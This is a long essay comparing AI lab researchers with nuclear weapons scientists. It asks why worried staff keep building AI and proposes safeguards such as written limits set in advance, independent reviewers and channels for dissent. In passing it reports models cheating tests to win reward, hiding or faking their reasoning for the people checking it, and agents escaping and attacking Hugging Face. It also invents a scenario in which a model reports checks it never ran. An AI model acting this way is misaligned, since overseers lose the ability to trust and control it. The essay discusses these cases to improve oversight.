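At Livermore, the group scientists belonged to was the laboratory, and its clearances and tests marked who was a member. In AI, one of the strongest groups is spread across many employers. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and people who study threats to humanity's survival.

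They examined four things that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads a book about superintelligence and decides to work on reducing AI risks. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends their spare time reading papers on how to make the models safer.

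The imaginary student is an example of how worry about AI can lead someone into capabilities work. This community teaches its members that AI is dangerous, whereas the group at Livermore taught newcomers not to be afraid. But that teaching gives members a reason to join the companies building AI, since someone who wants to make it safe may feel most useful there.

Members of a close community can also share the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that when researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, they left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One strength is a habit of criticism. A professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, people who don't criticise an idea are assumed to be ignorant about it. The community might benefit from more criticism of its estimates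 of danger and of its belief that joining a lab reduces that danger.

### Building despite the fear

The clearest evidence that fear is widespread at the labs is Mills's November 2026 report, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers there. The sources said the newest models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

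They were particularly worried about two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. But according to the sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully".

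One option under debate was to keep the most capable models for the companies' internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report does not show what share of the staff is afraid. But the fear is unlikely to be, as some outsiders suspect, just a way of advertising how powerful the models are, because people who speak anonymously to a reporter, or off the record to Sun, get no public credit.

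Gusterson's theory about nuclear tests may help explain the contrast with Livermore. He argued that weapons designers became confident because their bombs did what they had predicted. By these accounts, people at the AI labs keep seeing models do things nobody intended during internal tests. Gusterson's theory implies that such results should make researchers nervous, and they apparently do.

Researchers' fear also weakens the simplest version of the argument about technical pleasure, which is that enjoying the work keeps them from seeing its danger. Many of them give a high estimate of the risk, though they could easily settle on a low one if they wanted to feel comfortable. They might give an even higher estimate if they enjoyed the work less, but they clearly still see the danger.

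The pleasure of the work could still affect what researchers do about the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and keeps building may think the benefits make that risk acceptable, or that leaving would change nothing. Both beliefs are convenient for a person who loves the job and harder to check than a physical measurement.

### Pay, competition, mission, executives and pleasure

Pay probably explains a lot about who works at the labs. Sun mentioned that companies offer $100-million packages to poach researchers. She thought many people were moving to a few companies partly because they believed that anyone without shares in AI would have no economic power. Ordinary staff earn far less, but people can want money without denying the danger, so this motive fits those who are openly afraid of it. Pay explains less about the hours they work or the problems they choose.

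Competition gives a worried researcher a better excuse to keep working. If someone leaves and the replacement does 90 per cent as much, the lab loses only a tenth of one person's work. But the pay packages suggest that the best researchers are harder to replace than that, because a company would hardly offer $100 million for one person if the next candidate were nearly as good. So the excuse is weakest for the people with the most influence. It is stronger for a whole company, since its rivals would keep going if it stopped.

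**Belief in the mission** was probably the most common answer in Sun's conversations. It can justify building AI without justifying the present speed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise it immediately ends all death. About 60 million people die each year, so a five-year delay would mean about 300 million deaths that AI would have prevented if it went well, or 3.75 per cent of 8 billion. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. These assumptions strongly favour haste, and they ignore future generations. A researcher who thinks a delay would reduce the risk that much needs another reason to hurry, and the usual one is competition.

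Executives, not staff, decide what the company trains, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Executive control can explain why a company full of worried people keeps building AI, but not why those people stay. Executives also depend on their researchers. Sun thinks some executives who care little about AI safety pretend to care because they could not otherwise recruit the best people.

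The executives say they feel the pressure of competition too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and President Trump called such appeals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. Both companies kept developing more powerful models. Their leaders may sincerely want a slowdown but be unwilling to start one alone. However, calling for one also requires little sacrifice while nobody can enforce it.

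**Technical pleasure** has the least direct evidence of the five. Hinton named it, and Weizenbaum described an extreme form of it, but in programmers who didn't think their work could end the world. It seems most likely to matter early, when a student chooses a field, and in small daily choices between an absorbing experiment and a dull check. People may feel it more often than they mention it, though, because it sounds frivolous next to the risk of extinction.

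The main reasons people give for continuing to build despite their fear seem to be competition and the hope of benefits, followed closely by money. Enjoying the work probably makes those reasons easier to accept, since a worried researcher who hated it would have less cause to look for an argument for staying.

### Other differences from the weapons laboratories

AI researchers can change jobs much more easily than weapons scientists could. A designer who left Livermore had gaps in their public CV and skills that few other employers could use, while an AI researcher can move to a rival and do much the same work. Fewer AI researchers stay because they have no alternative, so staying in the field is better evidence of willingness than it was at Livermore.

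Because AI researchers can easily change employers, those who worry about safety can leave a lab without leaving the field. At Livermore, the scientist who was terrified by a nuclear explosion eventually stopped working on weapons. In AI, fear has also led people to start new labs. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting commercial growth above safety. Anthropic may well be more careful as a result, but their departure also added another company training frontier models.

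Weapons scientists could say that an elected government had decided to have the bomb, and for many that settled the moral question. AI researchers work for private companies that answer to investors, which makes it harder for them to leave that question to someone else. They can still justify their work by pointing to rivals or to China, much as weapons scientists could point to the Soviet Union during the arms race.

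The products also differ. A nuclear weapon has done its job if nobody ever uses it, so its designers never had satisfied users. AI researchers can see people using their models every day, and use the models themselves. The pleasure of being useful is different from the pleasure of solving a technical problem for its own sake, and an interviewer could easily confuse the two. Daily use also shows people what a model can do, which is how Hinton's unease began.

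This last difference may be shrinking. In 2025, 20 participants gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, and half expected companies to keep them internal. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than anything the public could use. If the most capable models stay inside the companies, their developers will increasingly resemble weapons scientists, who could discuss the most interesting part of their work only with colleagues.

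### Evidence that would separate the causes

Asking people for their reasons will not settle which cause matters most, because the same person can sincerely give several. It would help more to see what worried staff do when one cause changes and the others stay roughly the same.

| If this is the main reason worried people keep building | They should |
|---|---|
| Pay | Leave more often once they can sell their shares |
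| Competition | Support binding limits on every lab, and slow down when rivals do |
| Belief in the benefits | Accept delays that make those benefits more likely |
| Executive control | Vote in a secret ballot against projects that the company pursues |
| Technical pleasure | Lose enthusiasm when agents take the interesting tasks, even if pay stays the same |

Anthropic's stock market debut in 2026 offers a chance to study whether pay keeps worried employees from leaving, since many may soon be able to live without a salary. If worried employees then leave much more often than unworried colleagues with similar shareholdings, money was probably what had kept them there. If they stay, something besides money was also keeping them, though some will have shares they cannot yet sell and others may want to earn more to give away.

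AI agents are taking over some teams' work faster than others', which offers a similar chance to study pleasure. A researcher could follow people in teams that automate early and late, asking them privately every few months what they enjoy, how large they think the risk is and whether they want to stay. A fall in enthusiasm in the early teams would suggest that the work itself had mattered to them. The study would need to include people with secure jobs, because people who expect an agent to replace them have reason to be unhappy even if they never liked the work.

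## What can a lab do so that enthusiasm does not decide safety questions?

A lab can improve its safety decisions without first settling why its worried staff keep building. Enthusiasm can bias how a team reads a test result, make its members attached to their own project, draw them away from dull checks, and leave each thinking that nobody else has doubts. Each problem has a different remedy, and none requires people to enjoy their work less. Reducing their enjoyment would be hard and might do harm, since enthusiasts found many of the hazards in nuclear weapons. The director of Los Alamos ordered staff to change their attitude in 2004, but this fixed little.

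Nobody seems to have tested these measures by experiment in a frontier AI lab. The evidence comes from psychology, medicine and the weapons laboratories.

### Limits written down before the results arrive

Kunda argued that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. When a test result is ambiguous, a team that wants to continue training can easily justify doing so. It can make this harder by writing down, before training starts, which result would make it stop and what it would have to learn before continuing.

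Medicine offers some evidence that it helps to decide how to judge a result before seeing it. Around 2000, researchers running large American heart-disease trials began to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who can pick the outcome after seeing the data have more chances to find a success. Ordinary care had also improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment adds a benefit, so registration may not explain the whole fall. Similarly, in Tetlock's experiments, having to justify a judgment helped only when people knew about it before they saw the evidence.

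A written limit does little if the team can reinterpret it. The design of Challenger's booster joints allowed no damage to the rubber rings, but engineers found reasons to accept some damage. A lab could let people argue for a new limit at any time but apply it only from the next training run.

Companies can also drop a limit altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft safety policy. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The final policy, published in August, left them out. The timing doesn't show why xAI removed them, but outsiders could no longer use them to judge the model.

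The drawback is that people set these limits before they know much. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless runs, a lab with 40 runs a year will stop about two of them unnecessarily. A limit that is too high may be worse, because the team can cite a result below it as proof that a dangerous model is safe.

### Reviewers who do not build the system

People who have spent a year on a project want it to succeed, and their reputation often depends on it. A lab should therefore have reviewers who are not building the system decide whether to continue, and the builders should not be able to overrule them.

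Bob Peurifoy's career at Sandia shows how much authority matters. He could block unsafe new bombs but could not order changes to old ones. The old ones took far longer to fix, both because he lacked that authority and because they were expensive to modify.

Reviewers can lose their independence even if no one overrules them. Gusterson and Cohn both grew less afraid of nuclear war while spending time among people who were used to the subject, and a reviewer who has lunch with the same team every day may pick up its confidence. A lab could rotate its reviewers and let the board, rather than the head of research, set their pay.

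But reviewers who stand apart from a project know less about it. OpenAI has instead moved safety closer to research. According to WIRED, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that Mia Glaese would lead across research and safety, and said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. That makes sense, because someone who first sees a model a week before launch can change very little. However, a leader responsible for both progress and safety may have to rule against her own project.

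A lab could keep safety researchers inside the teams but give the final decision on safety questions to a small separate group. The lab would need more staff and would sometimes wait longer for an answer. The group might also refuse too often, because people would blame it for accidents but give it no credit for good models. Excessive refusals would be easier to notice if the lab required the group to publish its reasons inside the company by a fixed date.

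### Pay for dull checks and for stopping

Students in Shin and Grant's study were careless at a dull task after a fascinating one. Researchers may also avoid dull tasks altogether. If they can choose between reading an AI agent's logs and running a promising experiment, they will often choose the experiment. A lab could make them more willing to read logs by rewarding that work with pay and promotion.

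At the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, managers' bonuses reportedly discouraged staff from raising concerns. A bonus for having few incidents would have the same defect, because the easiest way to earn it would be to report fewer of them.

A lab would be safer if it rewarded people for finding faults. American airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A lab could similarly plant known faults in its agents' logs and give credit to whoever finds them. It could also pay a team the same bonus whether its run finishes or stops at a safety limit.

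Equal bonuses might tempt a team to give up on a struggling project by calling it unsafe, and planted faults take time away from real ones. The evidence for these measures is also weaker than for the others. Nobody has shown that pay would have made the students more careful, and some people will find log-reading tedious however well it pays.

### A regular forum on ethics

The Livermore scientists who told Gusterson that their colleagues never thought about ethics were probably misjudging each other. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested a remedy for a similar mistake among new students at Princeton, who tended to overestimate how comfortable their fellow students were with heavy drinking. The researchers randomly assigned some students to discuss this misunderstanding and others to discuss responsible drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.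 Learning that other people share a doubt can apparently change what someone does about it, although this study only looked at drinking.

Talking about ethics doesn't always stop enthusiasm from deciding safety questions. At Robert Wilson's meeting in Los Alamos, the director, Oppenheimer, persuaded everyone to keep working on the bomb. A better forum would collect anonymous opinions before anyone senior spoke and require managers to answer its questions in writing.

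Such a forum might add less at an AI company than it would have at Livermore, because the company researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews said they already discussed self-improving AI regularly. Those researchers could still misjudge how many colleagues would support a pause. The meetings would take only a few hours a month, but people may speak less freely if they fear leaks. Staff may also feel they have dealt with a worry just by talking about it.

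### How nuclear regulators handle concerns

These measures only partly address what happens to the person who raises a concern. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, addressed this problem in a 1996 policy statement. The NRC asked companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. Managers should deal with a concern promptly and tell the employee what they decided. Companies should also offer a way to raise concerns without going through the immediate boss, such as a separate employee concerns programme. They remain responsible for how their contractors treat people.

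The policy statement is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids retaliation, and the NRC can fine a company that breaks it. The NRC can also require outside oversight and keep a plant shut, which costs the company more than a fine. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, workers had complained for years that managers punished people who raised concerns. In October 1996, while all three reactors were shut down, the NRC ordered the owner to let an independent third party oversee how it handled such complaints. The owner could not restart the reactors without the NRC's permission, so it had a strong reason to satisfy the third party.

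The NRC has a procedure for disagreement among its staff, too. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake first discusses it informally, then submits a written "differing professional opinion". A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision, and the employee can suggest names for one seat. The panel reports to the manager, who decides and explains why in writing. The employee can then appeal to a higher official.

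Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the reactors should shut down until the owner had shown they were safe. The panel disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The NRC published the file, so anyone can compare the two sides' reasoning. Peck got a serious written answer, but the agency he was criticising still made the final decision.

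An organization can also have a procedure that few people dare to use. At Hanford, the Energy Department is building a plant to turn radioactive waste from plutonium production into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager for a contractor there, warned that the plant's tanks might not mix the waste properly. Solids could then settle and trap explosive hydrogen or bring too much plutonium together. In July 2010, shortly after he submitted a list of unresolved problems, he lost his position on the project. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that can make recommendations about defence nuclear sites but cannot give orders.

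The board's investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and read more than 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 the board concluded that the plant's safety culture was flawed. It found that the behavior of managers at both the Energy Department and the contractors discouraged people from reporting technical safety concerns, especially ones that threatened the schedule or the budget. This happened even though the department had its own procedure for differing professional opinions, in place since 2006.

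The department accepted the board's recommendation but disputed some of its findings. In January 2012, a review by the department's own oversight office found that many employees were reluctant to challenge management. Later that year, the department stopped building the part of the plant where the mixing problem was worst. Tamosaitis's employer denied retaliating against him and paid $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit.

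The pressure at Hanford came from deadlines and money, and love of the engineering seems to have had little to do with it. Reviewers and written limits would help against that pressure too, so labs have reason to adopt them even if technical pleasure matters less than its critics think.

### Should AI labs run like nuclear plants?

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. His main example was the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face.

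A safety staffer who quit OpenAI argued that frontier labs should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of running reactors or making aeroplanes safe.

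Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, said they were trying to make good choices, and did not accuse them of loving the work too much. To explain why he hadn't changed the company from inside, he said everyone was "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Wilson had a similar memory of Los Alamos in 1945. Robinson concluded that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company.

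OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security and monitoring. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives the reply some support. But that was a decision about release, and Robinson's main example was a failure during testing.

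One objection is that the nuclear industry also learned by trial and error. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safety of existing reactors to decades of practice that included "extensive trial and error", and notes that many rules followed the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. AI labs that copied only the finished system would be copying rules written in response to another industry's accidents. Robinson could reply that this is a reason to start early, because some AI failures might be impossible to reverse, as Stelling and colleagues point out, and the AI industry could not learn from an accident that destroyed it.

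It is also harder to say what makes an AI model safe than what makes a nuclear reactor safe. Reactor engineers know which events they must prevent, such as a melting core, and can calculate how heat builds up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several ways AI differs, including that people cannot readily inspect how models work and that safety goals may be ambiguous.

The layers of protection that Robinson wants help most when they fail independently. Two independent checks that each miss one dangerous failure in 100 will together miss one in 10,000. But if both are AI monitors with similar training, they may miss the same failures, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A lab would need different kinds of checks, such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a person who reviews the model's actions, and a network that always blocks the model's access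 to the internet.

Nuclear rules can also make an organization look safe when it isn't. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan before the Fukushima accident of 2011, which found that its system of nuclear governance encouraged a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Serious problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. Hanford is a similar American example. This is probably the strongest objection to simply importing nuclear rules, but it is weaker against Robinson, who wanted the debate to go beyond specific rules to the culture inside the companies.

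Executives are most likely to object that a lab that plans as slowly as a reactor operator may fall behind one that does not, leaving the less careful company to build the most capable models. That is a good argument against one company doing it alone, but it is weak against a rule that binds all of them. Such a rule is roughly what Robinson meant by incentives from outside.

The nuclear practices that seem easiest to transfer are those that concern people. An AI company can hire someone who has run an airline's incident reporting, or give a dissenting researcher a panel hearing and a written answer, without having a theory of how its models work.

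### What the companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies agreed to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, assessed the policies of the twelve companies that had done so, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, they gave a policy 0 per cent if it omitted the subject, 10 per cent for a bare mention, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent for increasingly detailed commitments. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores.

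Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, based on a single criterion about whether attention to risk is part of everyday work. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers could describe early signs of danger. Anthropic scored 50 per cent, largely for compulsory information security training, which would do little to make a researcher question an exciting project.

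The researchers scored the freedom to speak up separately from risk culture, and Anthropic got 90 per cent for it. In its policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and protection from retaliation. So the finding on risk culture does not mean that the eight companies silence their staff.

The scores for the measures discussed above were mixed:

- **Limits in advance:** Ten companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.
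- **Independent reviewers:** OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and advises the company's leaders. The leaders can also decide without it, though a board committee can review their decisions and the board can reverse them.
- **Outside checks:** Anthropic promised a review by outsiders about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

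Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its rivals' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many low scores reflect choices that at least one competitor made differently.

These scores measure written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly, while one that broke detailed promises could do well. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third. The assessment used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The documents still matter because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer.

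The US government has asked AI companies for further promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The accord contains four voluntary commitments on matters such as internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called them "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

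The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
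| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Stan reports that, as of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary and no date had been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Millstone's owner had no such option in 1996, because its reactors stayed shut until the regulator was satisfied.

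Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. Two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. Companies could reduce this caution by stating in writing what staff are free to share.

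### An ambiguous warning

An invented example shows how the measures would work together. Ten researchers are four weeks into a six-week training run, and the model is improving faster than any they have built. In 3 of 200 tasks in a routine test, the model reports checks that do not appear in the test software's records. The model may have learned to deceive people, or the software may have failed to record the checks.

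Suppose 10 per cent of such runs produce a deceptive model. The test gives this warning in 60 per cent of those runs and in 15 per cent of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 60 of the 100 deceptive models would set it off, and so would 135 of the 900 healthy ones. The chance that this model is deceptive is therefore 60 out of 195, or about 31 per cent. A week's pause to investigate costs $10 million and, if the model is deceptive, would prevent an eventual loss of $50 million. Pausing is worth the money if the chance of deception is above 20 per cent, so the team should pause.

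Without the measures, the team discusses the warning on Friday. The leader remembers that the software lost some records last month, and a colleague remembers another fault. Both faults happened. By the end of the meeting, the team believes that healthy runs set off this warning 40 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the chance of deception is only 60 out of 420, or about 14 per cent, so continuing looks sensible.

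Four of the ten would privately have preferred to pause, but each thinks the other nine are happy. The person who was going to read the 200 records puts it off to run a more interesting experiment. A week later the test finds five false reports, and the team compares them with the three it has already accepted.

With the measures in place, the lab has already written down that it would pause after three false reports, along with the 15 per cent false-alarm rate it measured on earlier models. The leader can argue that the true rate is 40 per cent, but a new figure would apply only to the next run. The lab's ethics forum has made it a habit for everyone to give an anonymous opinion before the meeting, so the four doubters learn that they are not alone.

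A reviewer from outside the team then orders the pause. Someone whose promotion depends partly on investigations like this reads the records. The pause does not change the team's bonus. If the cause is a software fault, training resumes the following week. If the model invented the checks, the team goes back to an earlier version. An executive who wants to continue sooner has to explain why to the board in writing.

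Over 100 such warnings, the pauses would cost $1 billion and prevent about $1.5 billion in losses. But about 69 of the warnings would be false alarms, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the first five would all be false. If that happened, the researchers would have lost five weeks of work they love, and many would want to abolish the rule.

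## Why do insiders who see a danger stay silent, leave or speak?

Written limits and independent reviewers help only if people report what they have seen. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain to someone who might put things right (voice). Loyal members, by which he meant those attached to the organisation, put off leaving and are more likely to complain, because they want to stay and want the place to improve. Later writers often use "loyalty" for a third response, staying and saying nothing.

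One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. A lab could lose its critics in the same way if its most worried researchers resign.

Insiders who stay can end up keeping quiet or being ignored. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. James Thomson, who had been one of them, used the term "effectiveness trap" for their reasoning that they should keep quiet on one decision to keep their influence over the next. Colleagues came to treat a few of them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. AI researchers who told Jasmine Sun that a careful person does more good inside a lab could fall into the same trap, although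 they could also be right.

### What speaking costs someone who loves the work

An employee who speaks up may lose income. One who loves the work may also lose the problem they were solving, the colleagues who understand it, and access to equipment that no individual can buy. Some would lose part of their identity too. Livermore's designers, for example, had spent years becoming weapons scientists.

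A researcher with several million dollars in shares doesn't need to fear losing a salary, but still can't rent enough computing power to train a frontier model at home or get access to a lab's unreleased models. So the fear of losing the work could keep even rich researchers silent.

In an invented example, a researcher weighs whether to give a warning in years of work instead of money. She thinks the warning has a 5 per cent chance of fixing a hazard, and she would give up two years in the job to see it fixed, so the warning is worth a tenth of a year to her, or about five weeks. She also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her managers would dismiss her for it. If she expects ten more years of work that she couldn't do anywhere else, her expected loss is a fifth of a year, so she keeps quiet. A colleague who makes the same estimates but would be just as happy elsewhere after a year's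 search has an expected loss of only a fiftieth of a year, and so gives the warning.

If the chance of dismissal falls to half a per cent, the first researcher's expected loss is about two and a half weeks, and she speaks too. Love of the work can therefore encourage people to speak up when it is safe, as Hirschman expected of loyalty, and discourage them when it is dangerous. People don't actually do this calculation, and some would speak whatever the consequences.

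### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff ran the weapons programme at Livermore in the early 1980s. One of its projects was the X-ray laser, which the young designers William Broad wrote about were working on. A nuclear bomb would explode in space beside thin metal rods, and the rods would emit beams of X-rays at enemy missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed the rods. President Reagan had called in March 1983 for a defence against Soviet missiles, and Edward Teller was promoting the laser in Washington.

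In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Woodruff knew it was still at an early stage of research. He asked Teller to correct the letter, and when Teller refused, he drafted his own letter to Keyworth. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, would not let him send it. A year later Teller told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel blocked that too. Batzel defended his decisions by saying that Teller was speaking as a private citizen and not for the laboratory.

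Woodruff supported the research, and his drafts did not call the laser impossible. He wanted officials to have an accurate account of how far the work had progressed. Physicists were also finding that their detectors had probably exaggerated the laser's brightness, because the bomb made parts of the detectors glow.

Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 but stayed at Livermore. He moved to a small windowless office that colleagues nicknamed "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet government had exiled the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. George Miller, later one of the managers who told Congress that nuclear tests were indispensable, took over his job. In 1987 Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, complaining that Teller and a colleague had given policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements. The dispute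 became public that autumn. Woodruff then got a new post leading research on how to verify arms treaties, and later moved to Los Alamos.

In a 1988 review, Congress's auditors accepted much of the laboratory's defence, but Ray Kidder, Livermore's dissenter on nuclear testing, sided with Woodruff. The X-ray laser never became a weapon, and the government ended the programme in 1992.

Woodruff's case fits the argument about technical pleasure in one respect. Enthusiasts for the laser described it as more advanced than it was, and the laboratory let their description stand. But Batzel had ordinary institutional reasons to allow this, because Teller was the laboratory's most famous founder and the laser was bringing in money. Woodruff himself was not caught up in the enthusiasm. He objected to the false claims for two years, found that his director controlled who heard him, and then gave up his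 post. He did not want to give up the work, though. He stayed at Livermore, and when he eventually left, he went to the other laboratory that designed nuclear weapons.

### Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin

Woodruff was trying to reach officials from inside a laboratory, while other physicists already advised the government and could publish their criticisms. The historian Benjamin Wilson is much less admiring of these advisers than most in *Strange Stability* (2025). He argues that experts who advised on arms control also worked privately for weapons makers, and that their advice helped keep the arms race going.

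*Strange Stability: Learning from Scientific Myths of the Nuclear Age* (2026), an essay by the technology researcher Nathan Matias, sets out the argument of Wilson's book. Wilson describes a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which scientists could oppose fielding a new weapon while supporting research on it. The doctrine let them campaign for restraint without giving up their contracts. It would also have suited those who enjoyed weapons physics, because they could continue the interesting part of the work.

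Wilson's most striking example is an article on missile defence that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in Scientific American in 1968. Garwin had helped turn Teller and Ulam's design into the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb. According to Wilson, Bethe and Garwin's first draft supported an antimissile system, and the magazine's editors turned it into a criticism through what he calls "assertive hand-holding". Readers remember the article as two insiders' warning to the public that the system would not work. Later scientists took the pair as a model of the independent expert, without realising that both held contracts with weapons makers at the time.

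If this account is right, Bethe and Garwin were poor examples of independence, but they could still have been right about missile defence. Their main technical argument was that an attacker could confuse the system with cheap decoys, and readers could assess that without knowing who paid the two men. An editor can also persuade an author honestly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit antimissile systems, so this sort of criticism may have restrained one part of the arms race even if it also legitimised weapons research.

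The scientists' influence also has a less damning explanation. Matias reports that Commander Michael Axel, who reviewed the book for the US Naval Institute, pointed to how rarely anyone uses nuclear weapons. Officials have little experience to go on, so they feel pressure to rely on experts' forecasts. That could give a physicist power even if he had no contracts. Matias admires the book and says he is neither a historian of science nor a nuclear expert, so his agreement adds little to the case against Bethe and Garwin.

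Wilson's argument changes what counts as evidence of voice. Insiders may risk nothing by criticizing their industry in public, and may even make it look well supervised. The important question about any critic is therefore what they asked for and what they stood to lose.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon stood to lose quite a lot when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said in an interview that he had been there for four months, and that staff had to stay for six before they received any shares (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was giving up the work as well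 as the money.

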